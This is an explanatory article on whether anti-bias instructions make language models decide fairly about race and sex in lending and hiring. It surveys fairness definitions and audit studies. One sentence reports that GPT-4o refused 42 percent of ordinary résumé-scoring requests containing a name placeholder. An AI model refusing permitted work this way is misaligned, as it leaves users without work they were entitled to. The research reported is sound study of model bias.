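# When instructing a model to avoid bias requires it to reason about protected attributes

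## Why can avoiding bias conflict with ignoring race and sex?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and organisations also use them to help judge people. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination. That law, like similar laws on lending and education, restricts decisions based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or religion, known as protected attributes. An organisation worried about breaking such laws can add a line to the model's instructions telling it not to discriminate.

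Suppose a loan officer gives a model this prompt: "The applicant is a 41-year-old Black man who owns a bakery. He wants to borrow $40,000 to open a second shop. His credit score is 690 and the bakery has made a profit for three years. Should the bank approve the loan? Do not discriminate."

The model computes its answer from all of this text, including the word "Black" and the credit score. The closing sentence adds three words but doesn't remove "Black". A clerk could have deleted the word from the file before anyone typed it into the prompt, but once it is there, the model cannot avoid processing it.

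People also have trouble setting aside what they know. Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that someone who knows how an event turned out is bad at estimating what they would have expected beforehand, even when told to correct for it. In their experiments, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, shifted when race and sex were in the text. Both models are now well behind the leading systems. An instruction to avoid bias is therefore about what the model should do with information it already has, and it could handle that information in several ways.

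### Four instructions

The loan officer could end the prompt in any of four ways.

| Kind of instruction | Last line of the loan prompt | What the model should do with race |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | "Ignore all information about the applicant's race." | Give it no weight |
| Non-discrimination | "Do not discriminate." | Avoid discriminating, by means the prompt leaves open |
| Simulated ignorance | "What would you have decided if you had not known the applicant's race?" | Estimate the answer it would have given to a file without it |
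| Group-conscious | "The bank wants to lend more to Black-owned businesses. Take this into account." | Give it weight, in a stated direction |

The instruction to ignore race doesn't specify how much of the file counts as "race". *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a paper from the University of Birmingham, distinguishes two ways of complying. Suppose a Black respondent reports that a chip is red with 80 percent probability. A model can disregard the respondent's race but keep the report, or it can discard both, and the paper finds that models often discard both. The baker could lose out in the same way. If his file mentions that he chaired a Black business association, a model that skips that line discards evidence of his leadership, while a white applicant who chaired the Rotary Club would still get credit for it.

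An instruction not to discriminate leaves the model to work out how to comply, though some versions are more specific. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote one for the company's early model Claude 2 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. It prohibited discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal trouble for either. Another of their prompts told the model that its biases tended to favour groups that had historically faced discrimination, and that it should not let this affect its decision. It is hard for a model to follow that instruction without noticing which group the applicant belongs to.

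Simulated ignorance has a more exact target, the blind baseline, which is the model's own decision on the same case with the protected attribute removed. Researchers can find this baseline by editing the file and running the model again. The model answering the original prompt has no second run, so it must estimate the result. Tamkin and colleagues called one of their prompts "Ignore demographics", but it asked for simulated ignorance, telling the model to imagine a redacted profile and decide as it would have decided on that. Christian and Mazor tested the two requests separately, with one prompt that said to ignore gender and race information and another that asked what the decision would have been without it.

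Neither team tried a group-conscious instruction, the only one of the four types that openly asks the model to use race. Whether the other three avoid using race depends partly on how one defines discrimination, and US law defines it in two ways.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. An invented example shows how one can occur without the other.

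Suppose a company promotes people to supervisor only if they have ten unbroken years of service. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirement. The rule doesn't mention sex, but fewer women meet it because more of them have taken time away, perhaps to look after children.

Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb for such gaps, called the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The rule compares groups by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Here the women's rate is 30 percent and the men's is 60 percent, so the ratio is 0.50.

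A low ratio alone does not make the rule illegal. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that once a claimant has shown that a particular selection procedure causes the gap, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For Burrows, the question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The US Justice Department asks less of employers. According to its summary of a June 2026 legal opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The same opinion found the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, and as of July the EEOC planned to withdraw its 1978 selection guidelines, effective January 2027. The ban on disparate impact would survive the withdrawal because it is in the statute.

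The company could close its gap by lowering the requirement only for women until 60 of them pass, which would bring the ratio to 1.00. But a man with eight unbroken years might then fail while a woman with the same eight years passes only because of her sex, which is disparate treatment.

The company could instead drop the word "unbroken" and ask everyone for twelve years of service in total, with or without breaks. Then 55 men and 45 women would pass, for a ratio of 0.82, and nobody's sex would enter into the decision about them. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative, which the Justice Department describes as an approach that would be equally effective for the employer and produce fewer unequal outcomes. The pass rates establish only that the outcomes would be less unequal. The company would have to look at how its supervisors perform to learn whether total years pick out good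 supervisors as well as unbroken years do.

The company did use information about sex when it designed the rule, because it had to count the men and women to discover the gap and to see that the new rule narrowed it. It could then apply the rule without using that information.

A language model reviewing one application usually has no such separation. It sees no pass rates, so it cannot work out a ratio. If "do not discriminate" means "do not treat this person differently because of sex", the model can at least attempt it. If it means "do not add to an unequal outcome", the model has only poor options. It could ignore career breaks for everybody, which amounts to rewriting the employer's criteria one application at a time. Or it could give women extra credit because they are women, which again lowers the bar. The model cannot tell from the prompt which meaning the user intended, and the user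 may not have thought about it.

### How researchers detect the use of race or sex

Selection ratios are a crude way to find out what a model is doing. In the example, the ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule, but if two fewer women had qualified, it would have been 0.78 and failed. Real groups of applicants also differ in experience, schooling and much else, so a gap in pass rates may have nothing to do with how the model handles sex. A team that included Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School used the ratio when it audited language models as judges of job applicants. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

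The Wharton researchers used a correspondence test, which compares decisions on files that are identical except for a signal of race, sex or another attribute. Social scientists have used this method to study human decision-makers since at least 1970. The researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, then had 11 models rate them. Because nothing else differed, a consistent difference in the ratings has to come from the names and pronouns.

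Tamkin and colleagues built a much wider test. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to offer a job, loan, visa or university place. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 prompts. In one, a firm is deciding whether to hire a 30-year-old white female accountant with excellent references but little experience. A second set replaced the stated race and gender with names, which are a weaker signal. When the team showed a sample of the names to human raters, only 58 percent of the answers for the Black names matched the intended race. A small effect in a name-based test can therefore mean either that the model is even-handed or that the names were weak indicators of race or gender.

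It is harder than it sounds to write prompts that differ only in a protected attribute. Christian and Mazor found that the wording of those prompts changed along with the attribute. In a military recruitment case, one version said that a Black woman, "while young", had great potential, but the version about a white woman left out the qualification. They discarded five of the 70 cases and dropped age, which had produced implausible people such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. They then rebuilt the remaining cases from fixed templates, which gave 520 prompts covering two sexes and four races.

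They also wrote a version of each of their 65 cases that leaves out race and sex and uses "they" as the pronoun. These versions serve as the blind baseline and can reveal an effect that an ordinary correspondence test misses. Suppose a model approves the baker's loan with a probability of 70 percent whether he is described as Black or white, but 50 percent when his race isn't mentioned. Comparing the Black and white versions would show no difference, but the model has not ignored race, because mentioning it raised the probability of approval by 20 percentage points.

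A reader can also check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Some of Tamkin and colleagues' prompts asked the model to reason in writing about how to avoid bias and stereotyping before it decided. If that reasoning mentions the applicant's race, the reader knows the model considered it. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the model ignored race. Christian and Mazor cite research in which written reasoning was more likely to reflect the real basis for an answer when the problem was too hard to solve without it, and a yes-or-no decision on a short profile is seldom that hard.

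Training also affects how a model handles bias, before it receives any instruction in the prompt. Developers first train a base model to predict text. People then rate or compare its answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely. This adjustment builds in the raters' ideas about fairness, along with their preferences about tone and helpfulness.

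Tamkin and colleagues suspected that this training explained a pattern in their results. With no instruction about bias, Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. They speculated that the raters' preferences might differ from those of the typical American voter, or that training on examples meant to counter racism and sexism might have overgeneralised and made the model more favourable to certain groups in general. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) later compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, which have had further training of this sort, on choices between pairs of job candidates. The advantage from being a woman rose from 0.025 in the base models to 0.136 in the tuned ones on the study's scale, and the penalty for a disability roughly doubled. The weights on grades and work experience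 also rose several-fold, so part of the change may be that tuned models choose more decisively on every criterion. Either way, the model already favours some groups before it receives the loan officer's instruction.

### Correcting for race by using race

If race influences a model's decisions, an instruction to be fair may require the model to consider race in order to correct for that influence. Suppose a bank's model would approve a loan with a probability of 60 percent if the file didn't mention race, 54 percent if it said the applicant was Black, and 62 percent if it said the applicant was white. To decide as though it didn't know the applicant's race, the model has to raise the probability by six percentage points for the Black applicant and lower it by two for the white one. This correction adjusts applicants' chances according to race, but it also gives two otherwise identical applicants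 the same chance of a loan.

The model also has to estimate the size of the correction, because it has no access to the 60 percent figure. If it adds 12 points for the Black applicant when six were needed, he ends up at 66 percent, ahead of an otherwise identical white applicant at 60. This overcorrection favours the group that the correction was meant to protect.

Ignoring race in an old-fashioned credit formula requires no adjustment, because a programmer can delete the race column from the table. A language model has no such column. The influence of the word "Black" spreads through the whole calculation, and the instruction to ignore it is just more text fed into that calculation. If the answer does come out at 60 percent, we can't tell from it alone whether the model disregarded race or noticed race and compensated for it. The distinction could matter a good deal to a bank that must not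 treat people differently because of race, since compensating for race means using it.

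## Why does leaving race and sex out of the file not settle the matter?

A bank that worries about how a model will handle the word "Black" can have a clerk delete it before the model reads the file. Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the view that this is enough. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes in reaching its decision. The decision then depends only on the rest of the file, so two applicants whose files differ only in race get the same answer.

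*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a version for language models that concerns the output instead of the input. The model must give the same answer whether or not the text mentions the person's group. A model that had read the baker's race could pass this test if it gave the same answer it would have given without knowing it.

The original version appeals because it is easy to satisfy and to check. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls it extremely simple to guarantee. An auditor only has to read the list of inputs, without knowing how the algorithm weighs them. It also matches the familiar idea of a blind judge, and it seems to rule out disparate treatment, since a formula that never receives an applicant's sex cannot openly treat women differently. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), which criticises this approach, notes that the EU's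 Court of Justice has required insurers to set premiums without regard to gender since December 2012.

### Other facts give the attribute away

The oldest objection is that the rest of the file may reveal the attributes that were removed. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In their example, deleting a man's sex and whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile would probably not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. An algorithm can exploit such a connection even if nobody intends or notices it. In redlining, a lender does this deliberately and needs no race column, refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour.

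Some proxies are hard to spot. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles such as *Kauffrau* (saleswoman), and trained a simple classifier to guess whether the original name was male or female. The classifier was right 82.5 percent of the time for ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7 percent for Gemini's, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women.

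The same method could barely distinguish Turkish names from German ones, so how much the file reveals depends on the attribute. Leininger and colleagues also point out that a recoverable attribute is only a precondition for discrimination. A screening model's response to *Fachkraft* would still have to change somebody's score.

### The same fact can mean different things

Even if proxies were no problem, leaving out the attribute could still cause mistakes, because interpreting a fact correctly may require knowing the attribute. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that steers its most talented students into science and engineering, while the majority steers its most talented into finance. An employer who looks for talent among economics graduates, without knowing who belongs to which group, will pick the wrong people from the minority.

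In an extreme case, hiding applicants' group membership from a bank can leave both groups and the bank worse off. Suppose the bank needs at least 60 percent of its borrowers to repay. In one group, people who recently changed jobs repay 70 percent of the time and people who stayed put repay 30 percent of the time. In the other group, the rates are reversed. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, a bank that knows each applicant's group lends to the job-changers in the first group and the stayers in the second, and 70 percent repay. A bank that doesn't know the group finds that job-changers and stayers both repay 50 percent of the time, so it lends to nobody. *Protecting the Protected Group* uses an example with this structure to prove that unawareness can harm everyone involved. Real differences between groups are rarely reversed so exactly, and milder differences would do less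 harm.

### Rewarding long hair

The company in the earlier promotion example used data on sex to choose a new rule, then applied the rule without looking at anyone's sex. Algorithms can do this automatically. The designer gives the algorithm everyone's sex during training and asks for a rule that selects men and women at similar rates, but the finished rule doesn't receive sex as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how this can go wrong, using a simulated employer that knows applicants' work experience and hair length.

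In a smaller version with invented numbers, four men and four women apply for four jobs, and only experience matters for the work.

| Applicant | Years of experience | Hair | Experience only (11 or more) | Blind rule (years, plus 6 for long hair; 14 or more) | Separate cut-offs (men 13, women 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 14 | Short | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Man 2 | 13 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
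| Man 3 | 11 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Rejected |
| Man 4 | 10 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| Woman 1 | 12 | Short | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman 2 | 9 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Woman 3 | 8 | Long | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| Woman 4 | 4 | Long | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Hiring on experience alone selects three men and one woman. To even this out without seeing anyone's sex, the algorithm has to use hair length, the only information it has that tends to go with being a woman. Long hair has to count as six extra years of experience, because any smaller whole-year bonus again selects three men and one woman or leaves a tie for the last place. The six-year bonus selects two men and two women, but it rejects the most experienced woman because her hair is short and hires a man with ten years of experience because his is long.

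Separate cut-offs for men and women also result in two men and two women being hired. They keep the best-qualified people within each sex, and the average experience of those hired is 12 years, compared with 10.25 under the blind rule. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that if a designer knows every applicant's true chance of success, no blind rule can be more accurate than separate cut-offs that select the same shares of each group. But separate cut-offs openly treat applicants differently by sex (disparate treatment), which the blind rule was supposed to avoid. And if the other inputs reveal sex completely, a blind rule can reproduce the separate cut-offs exactly. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a rule should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex directly.

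It is less clear how often this harms people in practice. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the team created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Applying the method then changed 43 students from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, whose other details the algorithm associated with men.

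The argument is also limited to cases where equal outcomes are demanded while sex is hidden. An employer who only hides sex would keep hiring by experience and ignore hair, which would leave the gap between men and women unchanged. The earlier company's switch to total years of service avoided the problem for a different reason, since total service is plausibly related to being a good supervisor.

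### Two definitions that bring the attribute back

Critics of unawareness have proposed other definitions of fairness. The one from Dwork and colleagues, individual fairness, requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities of each decision the algorithm could make about x. D measures how much two such sets differ, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, typically from 0 to 1. If the baker and another applicant are 0.05 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points.

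Whether this approach is fair then depends on the measure d. In the example of the talented students, a good measure would place a minority engineer close to a majority financier, and writing one requires knowing which group each student belongs to. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply the measure, and they call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their proposal.

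Counterfactual fairness, the proposal of Kusner and colleagues, asks whether the same person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Both sides of the equation concern one person, who belongs to group a and whose file contains the details x. The left side is the probability that this person receives decision y. The right side is the probability that they would have received it if their group had been a′. Background facts that the file doesn't show, which Kusner and colleagues call U, stay the same. The two sides must be equal for every possible decision and every group.

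Counterfactual fairness uses a different comparison from a correspondence test, which changes only the word "Black" to "white" in the file. Had the baker been white, he might have grown up in another neighbourhood or gone to another school, and counterfactual fairness requires those details to change too. Working out which details would change, and by how much, requires a causal model, a set of equations that state which facts influence which others. Race has to appear in those equations because they are used to work out its effects on the other details.

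Kusner and colleagues use a car insurer to show how leaving out race can make premiums unfair. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a customer's liking for red cars is X = 2A + U, where A is 1 for people of that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. If two drivers both have U = 3 but only one is of that race, that driver scores 5 and the other scores 3. An insurer that leaves out race and sets premiums by X therefore charges the first driver more for the same risk. The insurer could give both drivers a score of 3 by computing X − 2A, but it needs to know each driver's race to do so.

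Some counterfactually fair formulas leave out race and use only facts that race doesn't influence, but the designer still needs the causal model to know which facts those are. Kusner and colleagues admit that the model's equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data, so two honest designers could disagree about what is fair and have no way to settle it. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related problem that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) objects that counterfactual fairness basically amounts to requiring equal outcomes across groups, known as demographic parity, which is a much simpler and more contested standard.

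Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and test scores. They assumed that race and sex affected all of these, then used their causal model to change each student's race and see whether the prediction moved. It moved whether or not the formula used race and sex as inputs, but it moved less when the formula left them out. If their causal model is right, leaving out race and sex was unfair in this case but still an improvement over including them.

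### Language models have no column to delete

The insurer has a table with a column for race, but a language model works with text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that unawareness is impossible for language models because protected attributes appear throughout ordinary text. Someone's dialect can reveal where they come from, and in languages such as Spanish or German, nouns often carry gender. Removing all of this could distort the meaning or leave too little to judge. In the baker's case, a clerk who deleted "Black" would also have to consider the baker's name, the business association he chaired, the college he attended and perhaps the way he writes.

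A first name alone can shift a model's choices. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill in a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, though this depended heavily on the sentence. Filling in a blank is very different from hiring, but *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) came closer with a résumé audit that included versions with no name. Adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one Gemini model's scores for an underqualified applicant and raised a Claude model's scores for a well-qualified one.

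### Can training make a model blind to race?

A model might also be blind to race in another sense, if its training makes it less likely to interpret a word as being about race. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that this happens and makes bias worse. They compared the base and aligned (instruction-tuned) versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The 9,232 prompts came in two forms. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed with a statement, such as that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts gave the model the same words and asked it to pair them up. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or for good and bad traits. An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the explicit statements. On the implicit prompts, it has to pair the words, so it should link "black" with the negative word about half the time.

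Sun and colleagues found that alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.13 percent but raised implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. To find out why, they examined a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They took the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt, inserted it into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and measured which answer became more likely. Positive scores indicate colour and negative scores indicate race. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt was openly about colour (0.189). The base model scored −0.022, close to neutral. They conclude that the aligned model interpreted the words as colours, so it didn't apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias.

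Pushing the small aligned model to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced its implicit bias. Replacing its activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as racial cut it to 42.4 percent. Explicit bias fell as well. However, some of the retrained versions failed to give a definite answer about 17 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent before.

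These experiments are good evidence that how a model interprets the words affects its answers. Whether the answers show racial bias is more debatable. Revolvers are often black, and many English phrases use black to mean bad, so a model that interprets the words as colours could pair them this way without any racial bias. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial.

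The result also changes when the prompts are clearly about people. When the team replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected from even-handed pairing. A file that describes "a 41-year-old Black man" is much more like the prompts with names, so the study gives little reason to think that alignment makes a model harsher towards the baker. But it does show that a model can produce a stereotyped answer without representing race at all, so unawareness inside the model does not guarantee fairness either.

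### The case for deleting it anyway

Deleting race and sex from the file can still help. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes this approach as generally insufficient but useful for reducing explicit bias. If a model reacts to a name, removing the name removes that reaction, even if other clues remain.

The clearest evidence comes from Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with men's and women's names attached in turn, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. On average, résumés scored 0.139 points higher with a woman's name than with a man's. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed 0.135 points of that difference, while one instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender had no clear effect.

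Deletion succeeded partly because of how the test was designed, since the two versions of each résumé were identical without names. Real men and women also write different résumés, and the experiment cannot show how a model would treat those differences. Deletion also created a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder and the researchers had to leave the model out of that comparison.

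The other advantage of deletion is that nobody has to decide how much to adjust, so there is no risk of overcorrection. Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity and counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, and both are open to dispute. A bank could avoid these disputes by running the model on a redacted copy of the file. But the answer is only as fair as the model's treatment of the information that remains. If the model marks down applicants from the baker's neighbourhood, it will still mark him down after the word "Black" is removed.

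## Can a model decide as if it had never been told a person's race or sex?

Running the model on a redacted file shows what it decides without knowing a person's race or sex, but someone has to redact the file first. A loan officer who pastes a whole application into a chatbot may not do that. The officer can still tell the model to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's race or sex, but then the model has to estimate what it would have decided without that information.

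Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2023 that a well-worded instruction could remove most of the discrimination they had measured in Claude 2. Christian and Mazor rebuilt the same cases in 2026 and concluded that such instructions do not make a model decide as if it didn't know a person's race or sex, and sometimes make matters worse. Both could be right, because the teams measured different things.

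### The gap between groups

Tamkin and colleagues compared how Claude 2 treated different groups on average. For each of their 9,450 prompts they recorded p, the probability that the model would answer "yes". They had designed the cases so that "yes" was the good outcome for the person, such as getting the loan. They then converted p into log-odds:

$$L = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

When a model is already nearly certain, percentages can hide a strong preference that log-odds would show. A model that would approve a white applicant with a probability of 95 percent can favour a Black applicant by five percentage points at most, however strong its preference. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 73 percent has log-odds of 1. In log-odds, a rise from 95 to 98 percent is about as large as a rise from 50 to 73.

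The discrimination score for a group is the average difference in log-odds between people in that group and a reference person, a white man aged 60. A score of +1.0 would raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent, and a score of −1.0 would lower it to 27 percent. The team estimated the scores with a regression that let each group's advantage vary by type of decision, but averaging the differences gave almost the same results.

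Claude 2's decisions favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, who had positive scores, and disfavored people over 60, who had negative scores. Black applicants had an advantage over white applicants in almost all of the 70 decisions. Rewriting the prompts as bulleted lists or filling them with typos did not reverse the pattern, but an anxious, emotional style made it stronger. The advantages for non-white and non-binary people were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race or gender.

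The team then tried adding instructions. The simplest said it was "really important" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, and other versions repeated "really" two or four times. Another said that the user did not support affirmative action. Two longer instructions worked better. One was the legal warning against discrimination in either direction. The other was "Ignore demographics", the request to imagine a redacted profile, which also told the model that the full profile was there only because of "a technical quirk in our system" and that using protected characteristics was illegal.

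These two instructions reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 54 percent. The new answers also correlated at about 92 percent with those Claude 2 had given without any instruction. Tamkin and colleagues checked this because a model could remove every gap by giving everyone the same answer. The high correlation meant that Claude 2 still distinguished between stronger and weaker cases. However, changing the style of the question altered the discrimination score about as much as adding an instruction did, so a bank could not assume that a good result for one prompt would hold for another.

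The prompts also had flaws. Christian and Mazor found two cases in which a "yes" answer was bad for the person, including one about suspending an account. In another case, about a counselling session, the stated gender belonged to the therapist and the stated race to the patient. Christian and Mazor also sorted the prompts into 1,890 groups. The prompts within each group should have differed only in race, but 91 percent of the groups contained some other difference in wording.

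Claude 2 is several generations old, but researchers still use these prompts. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, ran all 9,450 on six "decision models", which are language models built to return a probability for each option so that software can act on the most likely one. Without any anti-bias instruction, five of the six leaned in the same direction as Claude 2, slightly favouring women over men (by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds). The largest average advantage was 1.5 percentage points. Changing a man to a woman changed the most likely answer in 1 to 3.5 percent of pairs. One model, TypeSafe's Jev, also changed 1.4 percent of its answers when Havinga sent it the same requests again.

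### How the gap can close while the answers drift

A model can have a discrimination score of zero, meaning that the groups do equally well on average, and still give some people different answers than it would have given without knowing their race. For example, suppose a bank uses a model to assess a bakery and a flower shop, and submits each file once with a Black owner and once with a white owner.

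| Applicant | Chance of approval, race removed | Race stated, no instruction | Race stated, "Do not discriminate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baker | 60% | 64% | 85% |
| White baker | 60% | 58% | 70% |
| Black florist | 40% | 44% | 45% |
| White florist | 40% | 38% | 60% |

Without the instruction, the Black applicants average 54 percent and the white applicants 48 percent. With it, both groups average 65 percent, so the six-point gap disappears. But every answer is now further from the blind baseline, and the average distance has risen from three percentage points to 15.

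If the bank lends whenever the figure is above 50 percent, the white florist now gets a loan and the Black florist doesn't, although their files are otherwise identical. The bank would have turned both down if the model hadn't been given their race. The group averages don't show this because the Black baker's 15-point lead over the white baker cancels out the Black florist's 15-point disadvantage.

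The same comparison can be made in log-odds, where L is the model's answer to a file that states race and L₀ is its answer to the same file with race omitted. A bar over an expression means its average over Black applicants (B), white applicants (W) or everyone.

$$\text{group gap} = \overline{(L - L_0)}_{B} - \overline{(L - L_0)}_{W}$$

$$\text{distance from the blind baseline} = \overline{|L - L_0|}$$

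An instruction that raises everyone's chances equally doesn't change the difference between the two groups' averages. If an instruction helps a group in some cases and hurts it in others, the changes can cancel out in that group's average. The distance measures the size of each change and ignores its direction, so it includes both kinds of change.

The correlation Tamkin and colleagues reported doesn't detect a shared shift either. If an instruction added one to the log-odds of every answer, the correlation between old and new log-odds would still be perfect. They also compared the new answers with Claude 2's original answers, which the person's race and sex had already influenced. A correlation of 100 percent could have meant that the instruction had done nothing. Claude 2 may have come close to its blind answers, but a low discrimination score and a high correlation cannot establish that.

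### Comparing each answer with the blind one

Christian and Mazor measured the distance by comparing the models' answers to their 520 prompts with the blind baselines. They first gave no instruction about bias, then tried short instructions not to discriminate, to ignore the person's race or sex, or to answer as if they didn't know it. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no".

The instructions did reduce the systematic differences between groups, but did not eliminate them. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three instructions. Qwen also still favoured women, and did so slightly more than before when told to ignore the information or to imagine not having it.

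Meanwhile, the answers moved further from the blind baseline:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance (log-odds) | GPT-4.1: average distance (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Simulated ignorance | 5.46 | 9.24 |

If the blind model was undecided on a case, a change of 3.85 would move the probability of "yes" from 50 percent to either 98 or 2 percent. Answers were furthest from the blind model's under the most direct instruction to give the blind answer.

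Part of the drift was towards approval. Qwen was already more likely to answer "yes" when the file mentioned race and sex, and each instruction made this more pronounced. GPT-4.1 also became more favourable when told to ignore the information. Simulated ignorance raised the chance of a "yes" most in cases that the models would have refused if the file had not mentioned race and sex. A bank that adds a sentence about bias presumably doesn't mean to relax its lending standards.

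Christian and Mazor don't establish why simulated ignorance did so badly. The question may be leading, because asking what someone would have decided without knowing a person's race can imply that race was the obstacle, and "yes" is then the natural reply.

In some cases an instruction reversed the direction of the bias. When GPT-4.1 decided whether to award a scholarship, it favoured men by an average of 0.67 log-odds, and did so for all four races. The simulated-ignorance instruction overcorrected this, and the model then favoured women by 1.95. Before the instruction, if a woman had a 50 percent chance of the scholarship, an otherwise identical man would have had 66 percent. Afterwards, if the man had a 50 percent chance, the woman would have had 88 percent.

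In the same case, Qwen had slightly favoured women, by 0.22, but it favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. The two models started with opposite biases, and an anti-bias instruction reversed both. Christian and Mazor chose the scholarship case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen.

The models might have struggled because they had to imagine the redacted file. Christian and Mazor tested this by giving them one. The user first showed the model the full case and asked it to rewrite it without race or gender. The researchers inserted a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it. The user then told the model to think only about the redacted text and answer the question.

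This removed the systematic differences, so an applicant's race or sex no longer helped to predict either model's answers. But the average distance from the blind baseline was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, much larger than with no instruction. GPT-4.1 had become too favourable and Qwen too harsh, which an audit of group averages alone would have missed.

### How much of the drift is about race?

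A large change in log-odds doesn't always change a decision. A rise from 98 to 99.96 percent is almost four log-odds, about the same as GPT-4.1's average distance without an instruction, but the person gets a "yes" either way. We can't tell from the averages how many applicants would have received a different decision. The shift towards "yes" in cases the models would otherwise have refused suggests that at least some would have.

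Models also change their answers in response to wording changes that have nothing to do with race or sex. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Changing the patient's sex changed 14.9 percent of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 percent. Someone who tested only the change of sex might have concluded that the model was particularly sensitive to it.

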